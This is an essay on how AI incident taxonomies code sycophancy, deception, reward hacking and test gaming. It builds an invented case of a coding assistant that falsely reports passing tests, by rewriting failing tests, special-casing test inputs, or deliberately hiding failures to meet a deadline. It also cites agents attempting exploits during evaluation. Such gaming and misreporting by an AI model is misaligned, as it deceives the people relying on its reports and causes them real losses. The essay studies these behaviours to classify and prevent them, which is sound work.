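# How the AI Incident Database's taxonomies code sycophancy, deception and test gaming

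## The AI Incident Database and the behaviours its codes are tested on

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reports about harm involving artificial intelligence. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs it, and anyone can search it or submit a report. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, modelled it on the aviation industry's archive of accidents and near-accidents and on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number that everyone can cite. AI failures had no such numbering. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the AIID's front page had reached 1828.

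Many entries also carry labels from taxonomies, which are schemes devised by outside groups to sort incidents by the harm done, the technical fault or the kind of risk. A researcher could filter on these labels to find out how often chatbots have deceived people, or whether AI systems cheat on tests more than they used to, but only if the labels separate such behaviour from malfunction. That is hard because a chatbot that flatters its user, one that lies to achieve a goal and one that is broken can all produce the same false sentence.

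### From a document to a numbered incident

In the AIID, an incident is an event, and a report is a document, usually a news article, that describes it. One incident can have many reports. Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 when McGregor wrote.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how submissions are handled. A submitter enters the document's address, title, author, dates and full text. An editor then searches the existing incidents. If the event is already listed, the editor adds the document to that incident as a further report, and does the same for a later lawsuit or regulator's inquiry about the event. If the event is new and qualifies, the editor creates an incident with a title, a date and a neutral description of about 500 characters. Further fields name the developer, the deployer, the harmed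 parties and the systems involved.

In 2021 McGregor counted as an incident any situation in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm". The current definition is more cautious: an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" with an "implicated" AI system. The definition includes "alleged" because editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on every claim. An implicated system played an important, though perhaps not the main, part in the chain of events. In practice, the test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Near harm means that something outside the system stopped a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm. For example, it is near harm if a bank employee halts a transfer to a voice-cloning fraudster, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts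 down.

Editors check five things about each submission: whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether that system helped cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether the evidence is adequate. If a document shows a hazard but no event, as a paper on a theoretical attack does, editors record it as an "issue".

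Some of the guide's rules affect which cases of flattery, deception and cheating enter the database. Editors presume against including benchmark failures and model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, so cheating in a laboratory evaluation will ordinarily not be recorded. The presumption does not hold when the effects reach outsiders, as in incident 1828, where AI agents under evaluation by a testing firm attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Before recording a chatbot's false answer as an incident, editors look for someone who relied on it or for another concrete effect, such as psychological injury.

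The guide also tells editors that a description should usually omit their own interpretation of intent. This is sensible for a database built on allegations, but a lie differs from a mistake mainly in intent, and a coder who works from the description alone will seldom find evidence of it. The attached reports may contain more.

### The taxonomies and who applies them

Editors write the entry, and other people classify it. McGregor's design gives each taxonomy its own namespace, a compartment of the database that its owner manages without having to agree with anyone else. When the first taxonomy went live in July 2021, McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, gave the reason: reasonable people will classify the same incident differently, so the AIID supports several perspectives and endorses none as canonical. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three in use,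 and their contributors, not the AIID, answer for them:

- CSETv1, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the harm and the circumstances in which it occurred.
- GMF, short for Goals, Methods and Failures, labels what a system was for, how its makers built it and what technical fault contributed.
- The MIT taxonomy, which comes from a catalogue of published AI risks called the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts incidents by type of risk and by cause, timing and intent.

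The AI Incident Database still has a page, *CSETv0*, for an older CSET scheme, with codes for about 100 incidents, but it does not include the scheme in its list of applied taxonomies.

A code is an incident's value in a taxonomy field (the AIID calls it a "classification"), and a coder is whoever assigns it. The three schemes have very different coders. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two CSET annotators code each incident independently, colleagues review the result, and CSET checks a random selection before publication. Nikiforos Pittaras maintains GMF, with McGregor as a contributor. News articles seldom give technical detail, so a GMF coder marks each label as "known" or "potential" and attaches the supporting passage, according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page.

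A language model assigns the MIT codes. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends an incident's reports to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and picks the risk and cause codes, and a second request rates how severe the harms were. The tool stores a short justification for every choice. Mylius acknowledged that the tool still misclassifies some incidents. His spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human reader's. He gave no matching figure for the risk codes, the codes relevant here. The AI Incident Database labels these codes "Machine-Classified" on its incident pages.

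### One false report, five explanations

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an AI coding assistant to repair the shop's billing code. The shop has forty automatic tests, small programs that each check one thing the code must do. The assistant reports that all the tests pass, but six of them fail. The programmer trusts the report and installs the code, and the shop charges several hundred customers twice.

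This invented case would probably qualify for the AIID because it has a specific event, an identifiable system and a loss that resulted from the false report. If the programmer had rerun the tests and caught the problem, editors would normally have left it out. The entry's description would be much the same whatever had happened inside the assistant. The terms for what might have happened there have no official definitions, so the definitions below are working ones.

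An ordinary error is a failure explained by lack of ability, bad data, a bug or a misread instruction. The assistant may have run the tests in the wrong folder, where an old copy of the code passed them all. Or the software that relays test results to the assistant may have cut off the output before the six failures. Such explanations don't involve the programmer's hopes or how anyone scores the assistant.

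Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or works against the user's interests. In this version the assistant has the correct results, including the six failures. The programmer writes that he has been up all night, is sure the code works now and would like confirmation, and the assistant tells him it works. This is flattery because the assistant reports the failures when the code and results are the same but the programmer expects trouble. If it reports success to both programmers, sycophancy is probably the wrong explanation.

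Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used to train or judge a system without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The assistant's developers might have wanted accurate progress reports but trained it on users' approval ratings, which were higher for cheerful reports than for honest ones. In that case, the false report is a learned way of getting high ratings. It is also sycophantic because it flatters the user, and reward hacking is one way the model could have learned to do that.

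Test gaming is reward hacking in which the measure is a test or an evaluation. Here the assistant leaves the billing code broken and rewrites the six failing tests so that they pass whatever the code does. Its report is now true of the rewritten tests but not of the shop's originals. It could also leave the tests alone and write billing code that recognises their sample invoices and returns the right totals only for those.

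Strategic deception means causing someone to believe something false because that belief serves a goal the system is pursuing. Suppose the assistant has instructions to finish by midnight and writes in its working notes that six tests fail, that the programmer will halt the job if he finds out, and that it will therefore report success. Strategic deception explains this report only if the assistant registered the failures, since otherwise it only made a mistake, and if the programmer's false belief was the reason for the report, not a side effect. Neither condition requires the assistant to be conscious or malicious.

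More than one of these explanations can apply to the same incident. An assistant that rewrites the tests and then hides the change has both gamed the tests and deceived the programmer. A flattering report becomes strategic deception if the assistant is pursuing approval and gets it by creating a false belief. It is debatable when to call this a goal rather than a habit left over from training, and the answer determines whether a case is coded as sycophancy or strategic deception. A taxonomy that allows only one code per incident makes coders choose, even when the facts don't settle which code is right.

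### What the evidence would have to be

| Explanation | What an outsider could observe | What needs access to the model or its training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | A log with the wrong folder or cut-off output; the same mistake whatever the user hopes for | Whether the model had registered the failures at all |
| Sycophancy | Answers that follow the user's stated hopes while the test results stay the same | Whether training rewarded agreement or approval |
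| Reward hacking | A high score beside poor work, where the score is public | What the training measure was, and whether the behaviour grew as the score rose |
| Test gaming | A file history with rewritten tests, or code that works only on the test cases | Whether the model took the tests to be out of date or changed them to get the pass |
| Strategic deception | A report that contradicts the assistant's saved notes; steps to hide evidence | Whether the notes reflect what actually produced the report, and which goal it served |

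The middle column assumes that outsiders have the logs and the file history, or can run the same version of the model again. A journalist may have little more than the programmer's account and a screenshot. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, treat such gaps in knowledge as a permanent condition of the work. The AIID relies on public sources, which often lack technical facts. Developers know more, but not always enough, because customers adapt the system and logs may record too little or be destroyed or corrupted. Some facts are therefore unavailable to anyone, even with mandatory reporting.

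Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. Establishing sycophancy in the billing case would require a comparison using the assistant as it was that day, but the developer may have replaced it by the time a coder reads about the double charges.

Test gaming is probably the easiest of these behaviours to document from outside, because it can leave altered files. Strategic deception is the hardest, because its definition depends on why the system made a statement. For most entries, a code for deception could record only that a source alleged it or that a coder thought it likely. GMF's "known" and "potential" marks are one way to separate such judgements from established facts.

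### Three questions for each taxonomy

Unless the taxonomy passes three checks, a later reader can't tell from the entry's code which explanation of the double charges was correct.

One test of a taxonomy is whether it has a value for the behaviour. A scheme can record customers' financial loss in detail but have no value that covers flattery. This is not a defect in a scheme designed to describe harm, but the information is still lost. The value may have a different name from the behaviour. On the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, for instance, the definition of a broader category, on AI that pursues its own goals, includes both reward hacking and deception.

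It also matters whether that value excludes ordinary errors. A value called "false information" would fit all five versions of the billing case, so anyone who filtered on it would get the wrong-folder mistake along with the lie. Paeth and colleagues found that repeated work on definitions, examples and procedures reduced the disagreement between CSET's annotators without removing it. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), dated 30 May 2025 and posted on the database's staging site, includes a similar criterion for new taxonomies, that definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes over classification.

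Whether coders use a value depends on the codes on actual entries. If the value never appears, the reason is easy to misread. Coders may have gone through the relevant entries and never chosen it, which would be evidence that the value does not fit or that they do not recognise the behaviour. Or nobody may have coded those entries, in which case the zero is evidence only of a shortage of coders.

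The second possibility is realistic for all three schemes. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSETv1 codes and 188 with GMF codes, out of more than 750, so each scheme had left at least seven in ten incidents uncoded. The MIT codes cover more incidents, as one would expect of codes assigned by machine. In July 2026 the counts on the AIID's MIT page added up to 988 incidents, while incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of that month (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Editors retire duplicates, so there are fewer incidents than the highest number suggests, but duplicates are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. An entry without an MIT code on the AIID may still have one elsewhere. The MIT AI Risk Repository hosts a separate tracker and claims that a language-model pipeline run by Arcola AI has classified every incident in the database.

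The taxonomy pages list only the five most frequent values for each field, so a value missing from the list may still have incidents under it. Coders never see some events, because the database excludes failures that stay within testing.

Each incident's entry has a line naming the taxonomies that coders have applied to it. For incident 1152, which involves an AI coding agent made by Replit, that line lists only MIT. Coders have not applied GMF to this incident, so the lack of a GMF code doesn't show whether GMF has a suitable one.

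## Harm: what the CSET taxonomies record

CSETv1 has several dozen fields, and most describe who suffered harm, what kind of harm it was and where the system was operating. An annotator answers a series of narrow questions about an incident and combines the answers to determine whether "AI harm" occurred. No field covers the type of failure, and the only field on intent concerns the people who built or deployed the system.

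### The four elements of AI harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's definition of AI harm, which has four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, a direct link between that harm and a system's behaviour, and a system that counts as AI. An incident that lacks any of the four can stay in the AI Incident Database, but CSET does not count it as AI harm. Of the 82 incidents that annotators placed in the information and communication sector, 59 met the definition, according to the database's charts of CSETv1 codes.

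An entity can be a person, a company, a place or a thing. "AI" covers machine learning and similar techniques but not fixed rules or statistical formulas. Hoffmann and Frase therefore exclude a decades-old equation for kidney function, although its race multiplier understated the risk to African-American patients. A direct link means that the harm would not have occurred if the AI system had behaved differently, though the system need not be the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check, so CSET does not count the crash as AI harm.

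Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe and later verify it. CSETv1 counts injury (even scraped skin), financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Nobody can observe intangible harm directly, though its effects may be visible. CSETv1 tracks three kinds: detrimental content such as misinformation or hate speech, differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of civil liberties, human rights or democratic norms. The annotator looks for a specific victim, identifiable in principle, when coding tangible harm, but a describable group such as Twitter users is enough for intangible harm.

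CSET calls harm that occurred an event and harm that could reasonably have occurred an issue. A near-miss is an issue in which the harm was imminent. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light and drives through it. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is an event, and if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near-miss. If the junction is empty, it is still an issue, because the same failure could hurt someone later. CSETv1 makes these distinctions only for tangible harm. They are harder to make for intangible harm, and the reports in the AIID often lack the necessary detail.

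Three autonomy levels describe how much human oversight the system had at the time. At level 1, it operates with no simultaneous oversight. At level 2, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. At level 3, it supplies information or a suggestion, and a person decides whether to act on it.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page lists all the fields, including eight questions about the setting of the incident. Four concern tests or demonstrations of the AI system by its makers or users, in controlled or operational conditions. A controlled setting might be an isolated computer or a closed driving range, while operational conditions resemble real use. CSET included the questions on setting because some settings are more likely than others to expose people to harm. Paeth and colleagues credit these questions with reducing disagreement between annotators.

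None of the four covers how the system behaved during the test. A model that crashes in a laboratory evaluation and one that passes it by copying the answer key both get a "yes" for a test by developers in controlled conditions.

### The billing case under CSETv1

For the double charges in the invented billing case, an annotator who followed CSET's definitions would probably give these answers:

| CSETv1 field | Ordinary error | Flattery | Test gaming | Strategic deception |
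|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible harm | Occurred: financial loss | Occurred: financial loss | Occurred: financial loss | Occurred: financial loss |
| Identifiable victim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI system involved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct link to the harm | Yes, or "maybe" if other software cut off the test output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detrimental content | Yes, if a false progress report counts as misinformation | Yes, on the same condition | Doubtful: the report is true of the rewritten tests | Yes, on the same condition |
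| Autonomy | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3, or level 1 for the unsupervised rewriting | Level 3 |
| Built or deployed to do the harm | No | No | No | No |
| Test or demonstration of the AI system | No | No | No | No |

Most rows are identical because the customers lost the same amount of money in every version. The last row is "no" throughout because the shop's forty tests check the billing code, not the assistant, which was in ordinary use.

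Three answers might change, but none would help a reader tell the versions apart. The direct link becomes doubtful only if the assistant received incomplete output from another program, and the answer then depends on whether the annotator treats that program as part of the AI system. If the assistant had run the tests in the wrong folder, the answer would be a plain "yes", as it is for the lie. The autonomy level depends on supervision, so an unsupervised assistant would get the same level whether it correctly updated outdated tests or rewrote them to cheat.

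The field for detrimental content would be misleading. Its examples include misinformation, deepfakes, insults and scam emails, and it doesn't require intent to mislead. An honest mistake about the tests could therefore get a "yes", while the assistant that rewrote them might get a "no" because its report was literally true.

In the intent field, annotators answer the question "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" If yes, they also record whether the harm was the expected one. The question works for an app that someone built to make fake nude images. An assistant that lies to meet a midnight deadline gets a "no", because neither its developer nor the shop wanted customers to pay twice.

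CSETv1 also has free-text fields for notes and for a description of the system, where a careful annotator could write that the assistant had rewritten the tests or hidden the failures. Someone reading that entry would learn what happened, but searching the database for similar cases would depend on annotators having used the same words.

### Type of problem and intent in CSETv0

CSET's first scheme, from 2021, did have a field for the type of problem. The AI Incident Database lists it as "Causative factors within AI system", and it uses three named types of failure:

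- Specification means that the system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc". It has 45 incidents.
- Robustness means that the system operated unsafely because of features or changes in its environment or its inputs. It has 35 incidents.
- Assurance means that people could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation. It has 16 incidents.

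Twenty-two incidents have the value "Unknown/unclear". The four counts add up to 118, but CSETv0 covers about 100 incidents, so some incidents must have more than one value.

Reward hacking fits the definition of specification well. The shop wanted working billing code, but the assistant produced code that only satisfied the tests, so its behaviour differed from what the shop intended. Flattery also fits, since the developer presumably wanted accurate progress reports, and so does strategic deception. On a literal reading, even testing an old copy of the code in the wrong folder qualifies, because nobody intended the assistant to do that.

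An annotator could avoid that last result by coding errors that come from the environment or the input, such as the old copy of the code and the cut-off output, as robustness. CSETv0 would then let the annotator distinguish these two errors from flattery, gaming and deception, which CSETv1 does not. Errors that come from lack of ability would still not be distinguished. If the assistant had the full test output and misread it, nothing was unusual about the environment, and the annotator would have to choose between specification and "unclear".

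The definition of assurance concerns whether people could monitor the system. They may fail to do so because a log is missing or because nobody looked, even if the system hid nothing. An assurance code would therefore be as reasonable for an honest mistake that the shop had no means of checking as for a concealed lie.

Reward hacking could fall under "specification", but a researcher could not use that category to count cases of it. The 45 incidents may include some. They come from a set in which the most common applications were decision support, autonomous driving and recommendation engines. CSET devised the scheme before ChatGPT was released.

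CSETv0 also has a "Probable level of intent" field, with 72 incidents under "Accident", 24 under "Unclear" and 4 under "Deliberate or expected". An incident counts as deliberate or expected if the system acted more or less as at least one person responsible for it expected, and as an accident if the harm arose because the system acted unexpectedly.

Under these definitions, the report about the lying assistant is an accident, because neither the developer nor the shop expected it to lie. An annotator could defend coding the flattery as "deliberate or expected" if the developer had noticed before release that the model tended to agree with anxious users. Because the field records what people foresaw, a system that deceived someone in pursuit of a goal would normally be in the same group as one that malfunctioned.

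### What changed between the two versions

CSETv1 dropped the field for causative factors. It also dropped psychological harm, the second most common harm type in CSETv0, with 18 incidents. This matters for sycophancy because a chatbot that agrees with a distressed user may do harm that is neither physical nor financial. CSETv1 also dropped the overall severity scale, which ran from negligible to critical, though Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and the spread of harm in later work.

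CSETv1 records harm much more strictly than CSETv0. CSETv0 has a single field for whether harm occurred or nearly occurred, which is marked "unclear" for 44 incidents. CSETv1 asks separate questions about the harm, the victim, the AI system and the link between them, so a reader can see which element was in doubt. It also added the questions on tests and fields for whether a minor was involved and whether the AI was interacting with another AI. Its intent field is narrower than the old one but easier to interpret, because the old label "Deliberate or expected" could cover both a system designed to hurt people and a system with side effects that its owner foresaw.

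Hoffmann and Frase do not explain why the field for causative factors disappeared. It may have been dropped because news reports contain too little technical detail. CSETv1 has an optional field for the system's tools and methods, but according to its instructions, annotators will probably not have enough information to complete it. A field on the type of failure would have had the same problem. CSET's earlier annotators nevertheless named a cause for more than three-quarters of their incidents. They may have had better evidence than news reports usually provide, or they may have been willing to guess. Readers cannot tell which, because CSETv0 does not record how confident the annotators were.

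### Who coded the incidents, and until when

CSET's double annotation and review should catch careless mistakes, but it is less effective against real disagreement about what harm is. Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible than tangible harm and were most consistent about deaths. One of their examples is a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it distressed the fans or the referee.

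Neither Hoffmann and Frase nor Paeth and colleagues give a figure for how often annotators agreed. Someone might be able to calculate one, because the AIID keeps individual annotators' codes as separate taxonomies, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-3*. The coding procedure for CSETv0 is uncertain. Its AIID page mentions two annotators, but only in an introduction repeated from CSETv1, which is not evidence of how CSET coded the earlier set.

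The nearest published figure comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate project that applies several taxonomies to AIID incidents by machine and rates the severity of harm on a scale derived from CSET's categories. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally considered only "fair", on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Small disagreements lower the score less than large ones.

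The two reviewers rated how severe each harm was, which is harder than deciding whether a financial loss occurred, and they rated only ten incidents. Their result is therefore not a score for CSETv1, but it suggests that careful readers of the same reports can differ a good deal about harm, even when they aren't asked about a system's motives.

CSET developed its taxonomy and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped annotating, according to the README of its public repository (CSET, 2023), which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The repository dates from 2023, but the README mentions June 2024, so CSET must have revised it later. Paeth and colleagues found only 214 incidents with CSETv1 codes on the AIID. Some of the nearly 300 may never have completed review and reached the public site, though neither source explains the difference.

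Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that CSET did not randomly select the incidents it coded, so they are not a fair sample of the database. The share of coded incidents that involve misinformation, for example, may differ from the share in the whole database.

Empty CSETv1 fields for incidents from 2025 and 2026 mean that no CSET annotator reviewed those incidents. The AIID has roughly doubled since CSET stopped annotating. A plot of CSETv1 codes by year would show recorded harm falling after mid-2024 only because annotation had stopped. Incident 1152, on Replit's coding agent, entered the database after that, which is enough to explain why it has no CSETv1 codes.

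Resuming annotation would fill these fields for recent entries, but it would not solve the problem in the billing case. CSETv1 has no value for flattery, strategic deception or test gaming, so new annotators could record them only in the notes.

### Recording harm and leaving out motive

CSET could reasonably answer that a harm taxonomy should record harm and leave motive to others. The shop's customers lost the same money whether the assistant lied or looked in the wrong folder, so a count of financial losses should include them either way. Hoffmann and Frase deliberately leave the manner of the AI's involvement undefined in their framework. They point out that AI can cause harm without failing, as when someone uses a working image generator to make fake pornography. A scheme that required a type of failure would handle such cases badly.

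Hoffmann and Frase present the framework as a common core that other organisations can extend with their own categories and details, and they give CSETv1 as an example. A group that cared about deception could add a field for it and still compare its counts of harm with CSET's. Annotators often disagreed about intangible harm, which gave CSET a practical reason not to ask them what was going on inside a system they knew only from news reports.

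I find this defence mostly convincing for the number of people harmed and the amount of money lost, and less so for prevention.

Hoffmann and Frase say the purpose of studying AI harm is to reduce it, and they describe incident data as a vital source of information about failure modes. In the billing case, the wrong folder calls for a change to the software around the assistant, while flattery may call for different training. A record that fits both explanations is of little use in choosing a remedy.

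In a later CSET study that looked directly at causes, Hoffmann sorted incidents by six "mechanisms" of harm. Hoffmann checked this scheme, which is separate from the AIID's taxonomies, on a random set of 200 incidents. Three mechanisms are intentional: systems designed for harm, misuse by users, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and the use of a working system in an unsuitable setting.

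Intent here again means human intent. Hoffmann separates the mechanisms partly so that policymakers can see whether they need to change the behaviour of developers, users or attackers. "AI failures" covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, with examples ranging from wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition to chatbots that threatened users. All four versions of the billing case would probably belong there. An annotator might add a failure of human oversight, because the programmer accepted the report without rerunning the tests, but that would also apply to all four versions.

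CSET's focus on harm rather than motive only partly explains why it has no code for deception, because its scheme for causes also doesn't separate a lie from a malfunction. That focus doesn't explain why CSET removed psychological harm. Hoffmann and Frase said they kept three intangible harms because these were relatively frequent in the AIID, of interest to policymakers and relatively easy to assess. They left room for psychological harm in a future edition, but CSET ended the annotation work a year later.

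### Psychological and epistemic harm in MIT's tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has since filled part of that gap. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker's severity scale began with ten categories based on CSET's and now has thirteen, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model rates each incident on every category, from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page reports that it covers 1,600 incidents, which takes it well past the point where CSET stopped.

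Epistemic harm usually means damage to what people know or to their ability to judge what is true. If the tracker uses the term in that sense, its two additions fit some consequences of flattery better than anything in CSETv1. Suppose a chatbot tells a user in a mental health crisis that his delusions are brilliant insights, and he becomes more distressed and more certain of them. CSETv1 could record a resulting injury, or perhaps detrimental content. The tracker could also record the distress and the false beliefs, and rate their severity.

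But a chatbot that doesn't flatter could get the same ratings. It might give every user the same false medical advice because of bad training data, and a user who believed it could end up as misinformed and distressed as one who was flattered. Some flattery would also go unrecorded in the new categories. An investor whose chatbot praises his poor business plan may feel delighted until he loses his savings, and the news report may mention only the financial loss. In the billing case, the programmer's false belief about the tests would get the same epistemic rating, probably a low one, in all four versions.

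The additions are more useful for finding cases than for classifying them. A researcher looking for flattery could start with chatbot incidents rated high for psychological and epistemic harm, then read the reports to see whether the system agreed with the user. Low ratings would be harder to use, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The 0.31 agreement figure does not measure the reliability of the new ratings, because the two reviewers in the June 2026 study used only the original ten categories.

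The scale also applies to single incidents, so it does not capture harm that builds up across many events. If a chatbot slightly overpraises millions of people and each becomes a little worse at judging their own work, there may be no incident to rate.

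## Technical cause: the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy

The customers' loss was the same in every version of the billing case, but the process that produced the false report differed. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is the only scheme currently used on the AIID with a field devoted to technical causes, so it's the natural place to look for that difference.

In the 2023 workshop paper *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor began by comparing AI with aviation, which has long had mandatory incident reports that include findings. AI has no such mandate, but they thought experts could still infer likely causes from public reports by comparing each incident with earlier ones.

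### Three sets of labels

A GMF coder describes the AI system with labels from three sets. Goal labels name the system's task, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition". Technology labels name the methods its makers used, such as "Transformer", the type of neural network behind most current chatbots. Failure labels give technical reasons for the harm, such as "Concept Drift", which means that the patterns a system learned no longer hold because the world has changed.

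Each label has a name of one to three words and a description of up to about thirty words. The labels are deliberately broad, such as "Clustering" instead of a particular clustering algorithm. They form a flat list, although Pittaras and McGregor hoped to arrange them in a hierarchy later.

Coders can give an incident several labels from each set. The first 41 incidents averaged 1.20 goals, 2.43 technologies and 3.78 failure causes. A coder who believed that the billing assistant had gamed the tests and then lied about it could therefore record both, if both labels existed. But the labels don't show how the causes relate. Pittaras and McGregor give the example of a biased system that engineers can't diagnose or fix because its underlying model is opaque. A coder would apply "Distributional Bias" and "Lack of Transparency" and explain the connection in a comment.

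Coders can also add a label to the list when none fits, and Pittaras and McGregor expected the list to change as consensus developed among AI safety researchers. A gap in GMF is therefore easier to fix than one in CSETv1, where annotators fill in fixed fields.

### Incident 72, step by step

In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his Arabic post, which said "good morning". The event is incident 72 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which has 26 reports on it. A press passage that Pittaras and McGregor reproduce gives the mistranslation as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, but the summary in the AIID's *Incidents involved as both Developer and Deployer* gives "hurt them" as the Hebrew.

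Pittaras and McGregor use it to show how a coder gets from news reports to a technical cause:

1. The coder reads the reports and assigns the goal "Translation", which they make obvious.
2. The coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. One is incident 59, in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". Another is incident 216, in which a popular Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur.
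3. The coder draws on what specialists know about translation systems, including how they represent text and why they do badly in languages with little training material.
4. The coder chooses the technology labels "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning". The second refers to learning what words mean from the company they keep. Here the reports help directly, because one mentions Facebook's recent move to neural machine translation.
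5. The coder widens the search to earlier incidents that share these technologies.
6. The coder chooses the failure labels "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data". They fit a press passage about the many dialects of Arabic, which make mistakes common in machine translation.

The coder's result is a plausible inference from what usually goes wrong with translation software. The press passages in the example contain no findings from an examination of the model, and one attributes the failure to a "software malfunction", which could also mean an ordinary bug. Relying on past failures is reasonable for a familiar kind of failure but riskier for a new one. If the coding assistants already in the database had failed through lack of ability, a coder following those precedents would infer the same cause for the billing assistant, even if it had lied.

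A coder with specialist knowledge might reject the precedents and create a new label, but that takes longer. Pittaras and McGregor estimated that coding an incident takes 20 to 30 minutes when the coder also has to develop labels, and 3 to 5 minutes when suitable ones exist. At those rates, a thousand incidents would take roughly 330 to 500 hours with label development and 50 to 83 hours without it. A coder with a backlog therefore has a good reason to choose the closest existing label.

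### "Known" and "potential"

Every GMF label has a confidence mark, either known or potential, and at least one supporting passage from the reports, called a snippet. According to the AI Incident Database's GMF page, a known failure "almost certainly contributes" to what went wrong, and a potential failure probably does. Free-text comments explain the choice.

Suppose a newspaper had printed the billing assistant's working notes, including the line about hiding the six failures. A coder who had a label for deception could link the label to that line, mark it "potential" and comment that the notes may not show what produced the report. If the developer later published an investigation, someone could change the mark to "known" or remove the label. Paeth and colleagues say that one purpose of the marks is to allow such upgrades and downgrades.

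However, the marks don't cover weak suspicions. If a coder puts the chance of deception at one in five, neither "almost certainly" nor "probably" applies, so the coder leaves the label off the entry. Unless a comment mentions the suspicion, a later reader can't tell this case from one in which the coder never considered deception. Snippets are also limited, since quoting a headline that calls a chatbot a liar shows where the allegation came from but doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

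For the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 48.68% of the labels were known and 51.32% potential. Pittaras and McGregor attribute the even split to the shortage of technical detail in the reports. The 48.68% figure probably overstates how many of the technology and failure labels were known, because it includes the goals, which they describe as nearly always known. The averages imply about 304 labels, of which 49 were goals. If every goal was known, only about 39% of the technology and failure labels were known.

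The commonest labels on the AIID in July 2026 fit this pattern:

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Distributional Bias | 39 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

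"Generalization Failure" means, roughly, that a system performed badly on cases unlike those it was trained on. A reporter can sometimes observe this from outside, such as when a driverless car fails to recognise an unusual obstacle. "Limited Dataset" and "Underfitting" describe the training data and how well the model learned from it, which reporters rarely get to see. Both are among the most common potential failures but not among the most common known ones. A label for strategic deception would also depend on evidence that reporters rarely see.

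Pittaras and McGregor also take wide disagreement among coders over an incident as a sign that the system is opaque and its failure hard to diagnose. That may be right for incident 72, but vague labels would produce the same disagreement about a well-understood system. Pittaras and McGregor planned to show new coders the labels that people with other expertise had already assigned. This might give a coder ideas, but agreement reached that way is weaker evidence than agreement between CSET's annotators, who code independently.

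### Two meanings of "goal"

In GMF, a goal is the job that someone deployed the system to do. This differs from the kind of goal that strategic deception presupposes, which is one the system itself is pursuing.

The scheme's wording leaves some room for the other meaning. Pittaras and McGregor write of "what the deployed AI system was trying to achieve", and the AIID's field definition refers to a goal "pursued by the AI system". Read literally, either phrase could cover an assistant's attempt to finish by midnight by any means. In practice, coders have taken "goal" to mean the use to which a company puts a system. The five most common known goals are all such uses: autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24), chatbot (18), content recommendation (16) and automated content curation (15).

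The billing assistant would get "Code Generation" in every version of the case, because the shop used it to repair code whether it lied, flattered, cheated or looked in the wrong folder. GMF's only field for goals records the deployer's purpose, so an objective that the system pursued instead can appear only in a comment. This matters for reward hacking and strategic deception, which both involve a difference between the two aims. The shop wanted working billing code, while the assistant pursued passing tests, good ratings or a finished job by midnight.

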